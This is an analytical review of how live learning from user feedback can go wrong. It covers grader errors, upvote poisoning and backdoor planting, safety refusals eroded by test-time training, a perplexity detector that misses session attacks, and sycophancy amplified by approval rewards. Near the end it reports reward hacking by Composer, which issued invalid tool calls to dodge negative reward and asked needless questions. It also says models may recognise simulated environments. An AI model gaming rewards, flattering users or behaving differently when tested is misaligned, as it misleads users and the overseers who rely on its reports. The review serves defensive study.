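Most experiments on this difference use automatic graders instead of users. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such graders. If a grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, both at random, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, for example, the gap is 0.7, and the model still learns to prefer right answers, but more slowly. If the gap is zero the model learns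 nothing, and if it is negative the model learns to prefer wrong answers.

Some models tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after clean training, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also reports results close to those from clean training for most combinations of model and subject when up to 30% of the rewards were wrong.

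*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disagrees. It found no safe level of error, and measurable losses at error rates of 20 to 30%. Much of the conflict is probably due to differences in the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi note that the wrong labels in that paper were the model's own wrong answers, so training reinforced mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

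A model can also learn to trigger a grader's errors. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, built a grader for arithmetic that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word triggered a wrong approval only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a grader's mistakes are from its error rate alone.

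Larger batches don't correct a faulty reward estimate either. Some reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a second model that predicts future reward, because its predictions make small batches less noisy. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that an inaccurate critic can also bias the direction of the update, and that adding examples doesn't remove this bias. Systems that predict users' ratings with a second model, as Meta did with heart reactions, run a similar risk.

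Human ratings can be both noisy and biased. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared groups of raters who had judged how harmful some texts were. Raters who contradicted themselves also tended to be more permissive, so counting everyone equally made the result noisier and shifted it towards calling texts harmless. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 texts.

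### Poisoning by upvote

An attacker can coordinate errors on purpose. Hillel and colleagues tested what someone could do with an ordinary account, which lets them send prompts and vote on answers but not write the training text. Their simulated attacker upvoted answers containing a false claim and downvoted normal ones. They mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and trained an adapter with KTO, which needs only good and bad labels, averaging over 33 examples in each step. Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights, with some checks on Qwen2.5-7B.

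In the main experiments, the team poisoned 200 of the 2,000 examples. Afterwards, they gave the model a multiple-choice test, in which it had to pick between a normal statement and the false one. They also gave it an open-ended test, in which a stronger model checked its answers for the false content.

| False content and training method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, KTO | 51–65% | no clear effect |
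| False financial news, KTO | 80.7% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code, KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, DPO | about 11% | 5% |

Before training, the model had chosen the false statement about the animal 5% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

To see whether clean feedback would dilute the attack, the team varied the amounts of clean and poisoned feedback for the financial news. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time with no poisoned examples and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. The attack worked even though, at that ratio, about seven in ten training steps contained no poison and most of the others averaged a single poisoned example with 32 clean ones.

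The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it is. A model guessing at random would pick the false statement half the time, so 51% or 53% may mean that the model has become unsure rather than adopted the claim. In open-ended answers about the animal and the news, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge, even with as many as 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, 16% of the answers contained false content. Insecure code was the exception, presumably because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more frequent.

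Hillel and colleagues describe the effects under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but their own figures don't support this, since 11% is far below 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with a different attack, in which 10% of the DPO pairs were poisoned. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all those pairs but only sometimes produced such answers to new prompts. This is probably because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the higher-ranked answer likely. The study therefore gives good evidence that a determined user can shift what a model favours, but much weaker evidence that they could make it state falsehoods in normal conversation.

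### Why clean data may not dilute poison

Souly and colleagues found that an attacker's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, contrary to a common assumption. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made the models produce gibberish only after a certain phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

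Fine-tuning gave similar results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to obey harmful requests after a trigger phrase, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number stayed between 50 and 90 across the same range.

A short calculation suggests why. Call the direction in weight space that produces the hidden behaviour *u*, and suppose each poisoned example has a slope of size *c* along it. Clean examples never contain the trigger phrase, so their slope along *u* is close to zero, and they push neither for the behaviour nor against it. If the data contain *K* poisoned examples and the program uses each example once, the total movement along *u* is

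$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,K\,c$$

Adding more clean examples adds training steps, but each poisoned example still moves the weights as far as before. A larger batch with an unchanged learning rate would reduce the effect of the poisoned examples, but it would reduce the effect of useful feedback equally. Hillel and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result.

A small increase in the number of poisoned examples can greatly increase their effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports three training runs for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. The attack worked 31% of the time with 15 examples, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed near 95%. Around the middle of this range, the result depended heavily on which examples the attacker picked. A small company that trains adapters on its customers' corrections could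 go from mostly safe to mostly compromised with fewer than ten additional bad examples.

Small updates may help the attacker slightly. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model had to see more of them in total before it learned the backdoor. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, the same examples would do more harm spread over many small updates than in one large one. But the effect appeared only when poisoned examples made up a large part of a batch, which a real attacker would rarely manage.

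Clean data does help against some attacks. When Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made models generally favourable towards a subject such as Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. In some runs, Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison made models favour one product or organisation over another. Ordinary instruction training removed more of this bias from larger models, leaving about 40% in the smallest and under 15% in the largest. A live system receives clean feedback all the time,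 but people are using the poisoned model until enough of that feedback arrives to weaken the attack.

### Limiting what one user can change

If the danger comes from the number of bad examples, one defence is to limit each person's influence. Suppose 2,000 people cast five votes each and an attacker casts 100. If every vote counts equally, the attacker has about 1% of the influence. If the program first averages each person's votes and then averages over people, the attacker's share falls to about 0.05%, the same as everyone else's. The attacker would then need about 20 accounts to get back to 1%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open an account. Averaging by person also reduces the influence of a specialist who has carefully corrected 100 answers.

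Developers can also clip gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a maximum length τ. No single example can then move the average by more than τ/*B*. The difficulty lies in choosing τ, because unusual examples are sometimes the most informative. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analysed this trade-off for a simplified model. If a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the error left in the average is roughly

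$$b\,\tau^{-\beta}+\varepsilon\,c\,\tau^{\gamma}$$

where *b*, *c*, β and γ are positive constants that depend on the data. The left-hand term is the valid signal lost by clipping, which shrinks as τ rises. The right-hand term is the influence of the poison, which grows. At the best compromise, the total error is proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). If β and γ are both 1, this is the square root of ε, so removing 99% of the poison removes only 90% of the error.

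Replacing the average with a median gives stronger protection. If four people rate an answer 4, 4, 5 and 4 and an attacker enters −100, the average is −16.6 but the median is still 4. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to preference training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that, with an existing method, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference that nobody else cares about. Their own method estimates each rater's preferences separately and combines the estimates with a median, while allowing for uncertainty in each.

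They also proved that a strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can ever gain by lying, achieves only 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, where *k* is the number of raters. By a classic theorem about voting, such a method must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. The median method avoids these limits by making extra assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie, but it needs a lot of data from each person. Its error bound includes a term that grows like *k*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater. Ignoring constants, 1,000 raters would each have to make more than a million comparisons to bring that term below 1, but real users rate fewer than one answer in a hundred.

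Using medians also slows updates. The median of one correction is that correction, so the developer has to wait until several people have commented on the same thing, which may take weeks on rare topics.

Aggregating feedback most disadvantages users who are right when most others are wrong. Suppose 100 users rate an answer about a drug interaction. Ninety approve of a common but dangerous mistake, and ten pharmacists reject it. An average gives the pharmacists a tenth of the influence, and a median gives them none. Their votes look the same as those of ten coordinated attackers, so a rule that uses only votes can't discard the attackers' feedback without also discarding the pharmacists'.

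Majority voting among paid raters has the same drawback. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some demographic groups and the trained models inherited the bias. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that three people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and found that models trained on the majority label were overconfident on posts where people disagreed. The paper suggests that reward models may have the same flaw, but does not test this. Three labels per post were also too few to show whether a dissenting rater held a different view or had misread the post. A developer who receives a single dissenting correction has even less evidence, unless someone checks the answer itself.

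## Can an ordinary update damage unrelated or safety-related behaviour?

Even if someone has checked that a correction is right, training the model on it can make the model worse, because the weights that produce the corrected answer also produce many others. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it destroys abilities the model already had.

### How one correction changes another answer

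A toy model of a coding agent uses two weights to decide whether to ask for confirmation before deleting a file. The weight *w*₁ applies to every deletion, while *w*₂ applies only to backups. The agent asks with probability σ(*w*₁) for a temporary file and σ(*w*₁ + *w*₂) for a backup. If both weights start at 1, it asks before roughly 73% of temporary-file deletions and 88% of backup deletions.

A user now reasonably complains that the agent shouldn't have asked about a temporary file. The loss for this correction is −ln(1 − σ(*w*₁)), and its gradient is (0.731, 0). With a learning rate of 2, *w*₁ falls from 1 to −0.46. The agent then asks about 39% of temporary files, which is what the user wanted, but it asks about only 63% of backups, even though nobody had complained about those.

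The conflict is visible in the gradients before the step is taken. For a backup, where the agent ought to ask, the gradient is (−0.119, −0.119), so training on backups would raise *w*₁ while the complaint lowers it. In general, if *g*_A is the gradient for the correction and *g*_B the gradient for some other input, a small step on the correction changes the loss on the other input by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

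The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Here it is 0.731 × (−0.119) + 0 × (−0.119) = −0.087, so the loss on backups goes up. If the product had been positive, the correction would have improved the agent's handling of backups too. A model generalises from an example in this way, so developers can't remove shared weights without losing much of the value of training.

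The toy model can get both cases right. With *w*₁ at −3 and *w*₂ at 6, it would ask about 5% of temporary files and 95% of backups. But training on the complaint alone can never reach these weights, because *w*₂ doesn't affect the decision about a temporary file, so its slope is zero. The training data must also include a backup. After one step on the complaint and a backup example together, at the same learning rate, the agent asks about 82% of backups and 60% of temporary files. Enough further steps would fix both.

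Large batches therefore have a benefit besides averaging out errors. Feedback from many users is more likely to include examples of the behaviour that a single correction would damage. This isn't guaranteed, because users may never comment on behaviour that already works.

### Accurate feedback, worse predictions

In *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) tested a model on a stream of entirely accurate feedback. They replayed the public records of 3,321 jobs from two Python libraries, NumPy and pandas. Each job was an automatic check of a code change, and the model, which had about a billion weights, predicted whether it would end in success, failure, cancellation or some other outcome. Whenever jobs finished, the model took one training step on the true results. The step changed 12,288 added parameters and left the main weights frozen. A second version of the model started from the same weights and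 made the same predictions but kept none of the updates. Both versions could read notes on a few finished jobs.

The score ranged from 0 for perfect predictions to 1 for confident wrong ones. The model scored 0.181 with the updates and 0.127 without them, so the updates made its predictions worse. The updates did carry information, since training on scrambled results gave a much worse score of 0.331. A mixture of four simple predictors, two of which just repeated an earlier result, beat both versions of the model with a score of 0.102.

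For pandas, which supplied all but 83 of the jobs, the scores by outcome were:

| Outcome | Jobs | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,310 | 0.040 | 0.205 |
| Cancelled | 704 | 0.848 | 0.699 |
| Other | 192 | 0.269 | 0.733 |
| Failure | 32 | 0.939 | 0.764 |

The updates improved the model's predictions of failures and cancellations, which it had rarely predicted before, but made its predictions of success much worse. This looks like interference, although Zou and Donz did not trace the changes to particular updates.

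Some updates didn't even help with the jobs they came from. The first pandas feedback was a batch of eight jobs, all labelled "other". In each of three runs, the update raised the loss on those eight jobs, from 0.51 to 3.01, from 2.50 to 2.84 and from 0.72 to 1.35.

An update can cause such damage if its step is too long. The gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, and the slope may change as the weights do. If the loss is *w*² and *w* is 1, the slope is 2. A learning rate of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.8 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0.64, but a rate of 1.5 moves *w* past the minimum to −2, where the loss is 4. When Zou and Donz cut the change to a tenth of its size, the loss on the eight jobs fell to 0.10 and 0.14 in two runs but still rose in the third, so step length may not be the whole explanation.

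Shorter steps did not reliably improve later predictions. On the first 736 jobs, the average score (lower is better) was 0.297 with full steps, 0.320 with short steps and 0.210 with no updates. Short steps did clearly better than full steps in one run, clearly worse in another and about the same in the third. They fitted the finished jobs better on average, but the next jobs were often of a different kind. Discarding the old updates before learning from each new batch lowered the average short-step score to 0.223 and improved it in every run. This suggests that, at least at that step size, much of the harm came from the accumulation of updates.

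The same method worked well on another task, in which the model had to choose among four programs and learned how often each one failed on a few examples. Two updates cut its expected error from 54% to 29%, or from 61% to 25% when its starting weights had been prepared for such updates. Here the model immediately applied what it had learned to the same problem, and the changes were then discarded. Even so, choosing the program with the fewest failures was wrong less than 1% of the time.

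The job replay covers one small model and two software projects, and a single NumPy code change accounts for half of the overall score. Zou and Donz tried two other weightings, and the updated model scored worse than the one left unchanged under both. Their experiment shows that accurate feedback is not enough to make live updates safe, though it can't show that such updates usually do harm.

### Damage from repeated edits

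Many updates in a row can do far more harm than one. The clearest evidence comes from model editing, which means changing a model's weights to replace a single fact, such as a person's birthplace. Editing doesn't use user feedback, but like a live correction, it is meant to fix the model immediately.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested a range of editing methods on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They tried each edit alone and then applied the edits one after another to the same model. These are the results for a reasoning model of 8 billion weights, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, as the percentage of edited facts it gave correctly:

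| Method | Each edit alone | All edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36 | 1 |
| MEND | 36 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 |
| Looking up stored text (SCR) | 85 | 90 |

The edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Ten ROME edits lowered the model's accuracy on reasoning tests by only 2.7 points on average, but 100 edits lowered it to nearly zero. A developer who tested the model after ten edits might well have concluded that ROME was safe. With MEND, ten edits reduced accuracy to zero.

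AlphaEdit was the exception. It lost almost no reasoning ability after 100 edits, but its score on unrelated factual questions fell from 15.5 before editing to 8 after the full sequence of edits. SCR works like saved notes, so its score on unrelated questions stayed at 15.5, but each answer takes longer.

Ren and colleagues explain the collapse through the model's activations, or intermediate numbers. These vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. If an edit shifts the activations by *c* in a direction where their usual size is *s*, the relative disturbance is

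$$R = \frac{|c|}{s}$$

A shift of 0.05 is negligible where activations are usually around 10, because *R* is only 0.005. Where activations are usually around 0.01, the same shift gives an *R* of 5 and overwhelms the original signal. If successive edits push the same way, the disturbance grows in proportion to their number. In practice the disturbance can be worse, because the directions themselves start to move.

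The evidence for this account is suggestive. With ROME, larger disturbances correlated with lower scores on all four of the team's measures. But both would change as edits accumulate, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other, and AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the damage to repeated edits gradually disrupting the strongest directions of the weight matrices. Protecting those directions preserved much more of a model's general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Both explanations could be right, since one is about activations and the other about weights.

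The damage also depends on where an edit is stored. *EngramEdit* (2026) confines edits to selected entries in a lookup table for short word sequences, and penalises large changes to entries that many texts use. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, so collapse depends on the editing method and is not an inevitable result of changing weights many times. For a live system, the results with ROME still mean that a harmless tenth update is little evidence that the hundredth will be harmless.

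### Updates without harmful answers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so refusals depend on weights that later training can change. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studied how quickly this can happen in test-time training that updates the model before it answers. The study tested seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 50 harmful requests.

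In the mildest test, the model trained only on the request, learning to predict each token from the ones before it. It then gave ten answers before its weights were reset. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. A separate check excluded gibberish, which safety judges often misclassify as harmful when it opens with an agreeable phrase.

The main result counts a request as a failure if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. With LoRA adapters, the average rose from 4% to 17%. The second figure takes each model at whichever number of training steps did the most damage:

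| Model | No update | One step | Highest of 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Average | 4% | 13% | 17% |

The average is 13% if every model takes one step and only 6% if every model takes ten. The rise comes almost entirely from four of the smaller models. The two largest barely changed, although the team didn't tune the training settings for them separately. Training all the weights of the five smaller models had a similar effect to training adapters, with an average of 20% at the most damaging step counts.

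Antonelli and colleagues describe this as degradation without any harmful data. The training text contained no harmful answers, but it consisted of harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that training on ordinary text such as recipes or bug reports weakens refusals. The models may have become more willing to answer requests in general. On a second set of prompts, two steps raised Llama3 8B's failure rate from 0% to 24%. They also cut its refusals of harmless requests on similar topics from 30% to 10%.

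Deliberately harmful examples caused far more failures. After training on five harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of a willing answer, the models failed on an average of 95% of requests, again at each model's most damaging step count. The larger models did little better, with Llama3 70B failing on 94%. Putting the same five examples in the prompt, without any training, gave an average failure rate of only 11%, so the weight changes caused most of the failures. Examples from one category of harm usually weakened refusals in the others.

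The team also tried a commercial fine-tuning service, using Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B. Training on the request alone for five or ten steps had no effect there, but training on the harmful examples completely removed GPT-OSS 120B's refusals.

### The same conversation with updates on and off

These tests restored the original weights after every answer. A live system might keep its updates for a whole conversation, so an attacker's earlier messages could affect later answers through the changed weights. But a manipulative conversation can also gradually weaken the safeguards of a model whose weights never change. To measure how much the updates add, an experiment has to run the same conversation with and without them.

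Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, compared updating and frozen versions of four open models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, on 100 conversations. Each conversation had twelve user messages, the last of which was a harmful request. The updating version took a training step on each of the first eleven messages after answering it, but did not train on the harmful request before answering. The training changed an adapter that lasted until the end of the session. In the other version, the weights stayed frozen. Both versions received the same user messages, though their replies could differ.

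Updates raised the share of conversations that ended in a harmful answer by an average of 13.00 percentage points when the model gave only its most likely answer. The rise was 22.25 points when the model gave ten varied answers and a conversation counted as harmful if at least one of them was harmful. All four models got worse on both measures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share with at least one harmful answer in ten rose from 20% to 51%.

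Feng and colleagues then changed the training text while keeping the conversations as they were. If any weight change at all weakened refusals, the choice of text shouldn't matter much. The averages over the four models were:

| Text used for the updates | Most likely answer harmful | At least one of ten harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen weights) | 34.25% | 43.75% |
| The user's own messages | 47.25% | 66.00% |
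| Harmless text on the same topic | 33.75% | 43.50% |
| Harmful text on another topic | 34.50% | 48.25% |
| Harmless text on other topics | 31.75% | 43.50% |

On average, eleven small updates on harmless text made almost no difference to refusals. Individual models changed by up to 11 points in either direction, which could be chance with only 100 conversations each. This is the best evidence here on ordinary updates, and it is fairly reassuring. The danger came from updates on harmful text about the same subject as the final request. Updates did not consistently make two other published types of multi-message attack more effective.

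The damage was also narrow. When Qwen3-8B received a conversation's final request without the preceding messages, the adapter trained in that session raised the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 8%. With the same adapter, the rate on the final requests of the other 99 conversations was 2.1%. Training on a user's messages seems to make the model more willing to discuss one subject, whereas training on Antonelli and colleagues' examples of willing answers made it more compliant in general.

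The narrowness helps explain why one safeguard failed. Antonelli and colleagues had proposed a detector based on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. After an update, the detector measures how much the model's perplexity has dropped on the openings of 100 harmful answers. It divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, which is 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. In their own tests, which used the five harmful examples, the detector caught every attack with at most 2% false alarms.

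The detector flagged none of the 100 attacks in Feng and colleagues' sessions with Qwen3-8B, although 73 had succeeded. Its score can stay low even when an update makes one harmful answer much more likely. If an update lowers the perplexity of one harmful answer by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the average drop is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. Their ratio, the score, is 0.1, far below the threshold. Checking after every update was no better. At the original threshold, the detector flagged 80% of attacks but also 81% of harmless sessions, and at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, it flagged no attacks.

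Screening the messages themselves worked much better. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged all 100 conversations before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh message. By then the adapter had usually trained on several messages, so the operator would need to discard the adapter as well as block the next update. The test included only attacks, so it didn't measure how many harmless conversations the filter would interrupt.

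Both safety studies rely mainly on small open models and on temporary weights that last only for one answer or session. An attacker in such a system weakens refusals only for themselves. If everyone shared the weights, as in the simulated upvote attack by Hillel and colleagues, other people could receive the damaged model too. Shared weights might also expose private information. Training on a message makes its text more probable, including any name or phone number, so that text could appear in a stranger's answer. Neither experiment could test for this, because no two users shared an updated model.

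### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the answers it trains on. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models of 1 to 8 billion weights on one task and then measured their accuracy on others, including two sets of safety tests. In supervised fine-tuning, the models copied correct answers from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers and received a reward for each correct one. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the two larger models:

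| Model and task learned | Supervised: learned task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: learned task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
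| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Reinforcement learning did far less damage in every row. The columns for other tasks are averages, and a small change in an average could hide a larger loss on the safety tests.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning starts from what the model already does. Suppose a model gives one correct wording 30% of the time, another correct wording 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Rewarding correct answers mostly strengthens the first wording, because the model produces it thirty times as often. Supervised training on the second wording must shift nearly all the probability to something the model hardly ever wrote. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that fitting such stylistic preferences can disturb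 what was learned earlier, even when every training example is correct.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in a language model with 3 billion weights and in a robot-control model. They used KL divergence to measure how far training had moved each model's answers on the new task from those of the original model. In the language model, this distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. Such a measure would help the operator of a live system, who could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

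To check the explanation, they trained a small image classifier by supervised learning on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original answers. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the training method. Chen and colleagues agree that the model's own answers are important, but report that distance from the original model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments, so an operator shouldn't rely on that distance alone.

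The answers can come from a slightly earlier version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that a model forgot little or nothing during supervised training when it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Generating answers only once, before training, was not enough.

Replaying earlier tasks during training can also help a model retain its earlier abilities. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks, mixing in answers the models had generated for earlier tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. The drop was 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget and 2.3 points with a 1% budget.

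Safety examples can serve a similar purpose. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for professional fields on seven base models. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time when the adapters were trained only on harmless professional data, and 1.4% when safety examples were mixed in. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the professional data had no refusal behaviour to remove. But the comparison shows how much an adapter's behaviour can depend on whether its training data include refusals.

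Among live systems, the findings on reinforcement learning apply most directly to Cursor's Tab, which Jackson and colleagues train on-policy, and to Composer. They apply only partly to OpenClaw-RL, which trains on the agent's own answers but also uses hints drawn from the user's reply. The protection doesn't extend to systems that copy a user's rewritten text, to Sona's supervised training on listening histories, or to test-time training on users' messages.

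Even Cursor's training differs from the training in these studies. Chen and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could check, and Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success on the task. Cursor's rewards come from what users accept, reject or complain about, and its updates continue for months. Learning from its own answers may help a model keep its old abilities, but it does not protect the model when users reward the wrong behaviour.

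## What does a model learn when user approval is the reward?

Users can unintentionally reward the wrong behaviour by liking an answer that is bad for them. Developers want a model that helps people, but they can't measure help directly across millions of conversations, so they reward something that usually accompanies it, such as a thumbs-up or an accepted edit. Training then makes these signals more frequent, whether or not the model becomes more helpful.

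*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) measured the gap between what users approve of and what benefits them. The study asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so much less often. Researchers call the first chatbot's behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

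After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other participants and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions, so we don't know who later apologised, and some participants may have been in the right. But a developer who used these quality ratings as the reward would have been training a model to behave like the chatbot that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

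### How a small preference becomes a habit

Training can turn a small difference in reward, such as a 9% difference in ratings, into a large difference in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that seeks a high reward while staying close to the starting model. If optimised perfectly, this training has the effect of multiplying the starting model's probability of each answer by *e*^(*kr*), then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *k* is how strongly the training favours reward over staying close to the starting model.

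Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a fraction *p* of its answers. If every agreeing answer earns *d* more than every correcting one, the new fraction *p*′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{kd}$$

With *p* at 20% and *d* at 0.5, the model agrees 29% of the time when *k* is 1, 65% when *k* is 4 and 97% when *k* is 10. Only the training pressure, *k*, differs between the three cases, while the users' preference stays the same.

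The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agrees once in 100,000 answers would still agree only about seven times in 100,000 when *k* is 4. Training on approval therefore does the most damage where the model's answers are already inconsistent. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which way a model's behaviour would move.

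In a live system, the pressure can build up over many updates. If each update starts from the last one and *kd* is only 0.1, a single update moves the model from 20% agreement to 22%. Fifty updates move it to 97%, provided the gap stays the same and nothing else in training opposes the change. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, fifty updates would take about ten days.

### When avoiding a task beats attempting it

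Flattery is one way to earn approval without earning it honestly. A model can also avoid work that might disappoint the user. Suppose a coding agent receives 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one. If it succeeds with probability *p*, an attempt earns on average

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, an easy task with an 80% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.6, and a hard one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of −0.4. Any response that earns 0 scores higher on average than an honest attempt at the hard task. Holding back is fine for Cursor's Tab, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug expects an attempt.

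Composer found two such ways to avoid negative reward. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the developer did not intend. Composer acts through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format, and Jackson and colleagues originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid one. Composer learned to issue an invalid tool call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward.

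Training can encourage a response that never appears in the training data. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so making failed attempts less likely makes the alternatives more likely. If the probability of a broken call on the hard task above is σ(*w*), where *w* is a single weight, the average reward is −0.4(1 − σ(*w*)). This rises with *w*, so training increases *w*.

Cursor's engineers fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns a reward of −1, the average reward in the toy example becomes −0.4 − 0.6σ(*w*), which falls as *w* rises. Attempting the hard task still earns a negative reward on average, but a broken call now earns a lower one. The engineers don't explain how they found the broken calls.

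The engineers caught the second hack through monitoring. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question could not. Composer began to ask questions when an edit was risky. The engineers wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking remained advantageous however many questions it asked. The share of responses with edits fell sharply, and the engineers changed the reward to stabilise it.

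### Do real users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step from data collection to the final reward can contain a flaw. They argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with, since a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real customers want working code. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there to raise its reward.

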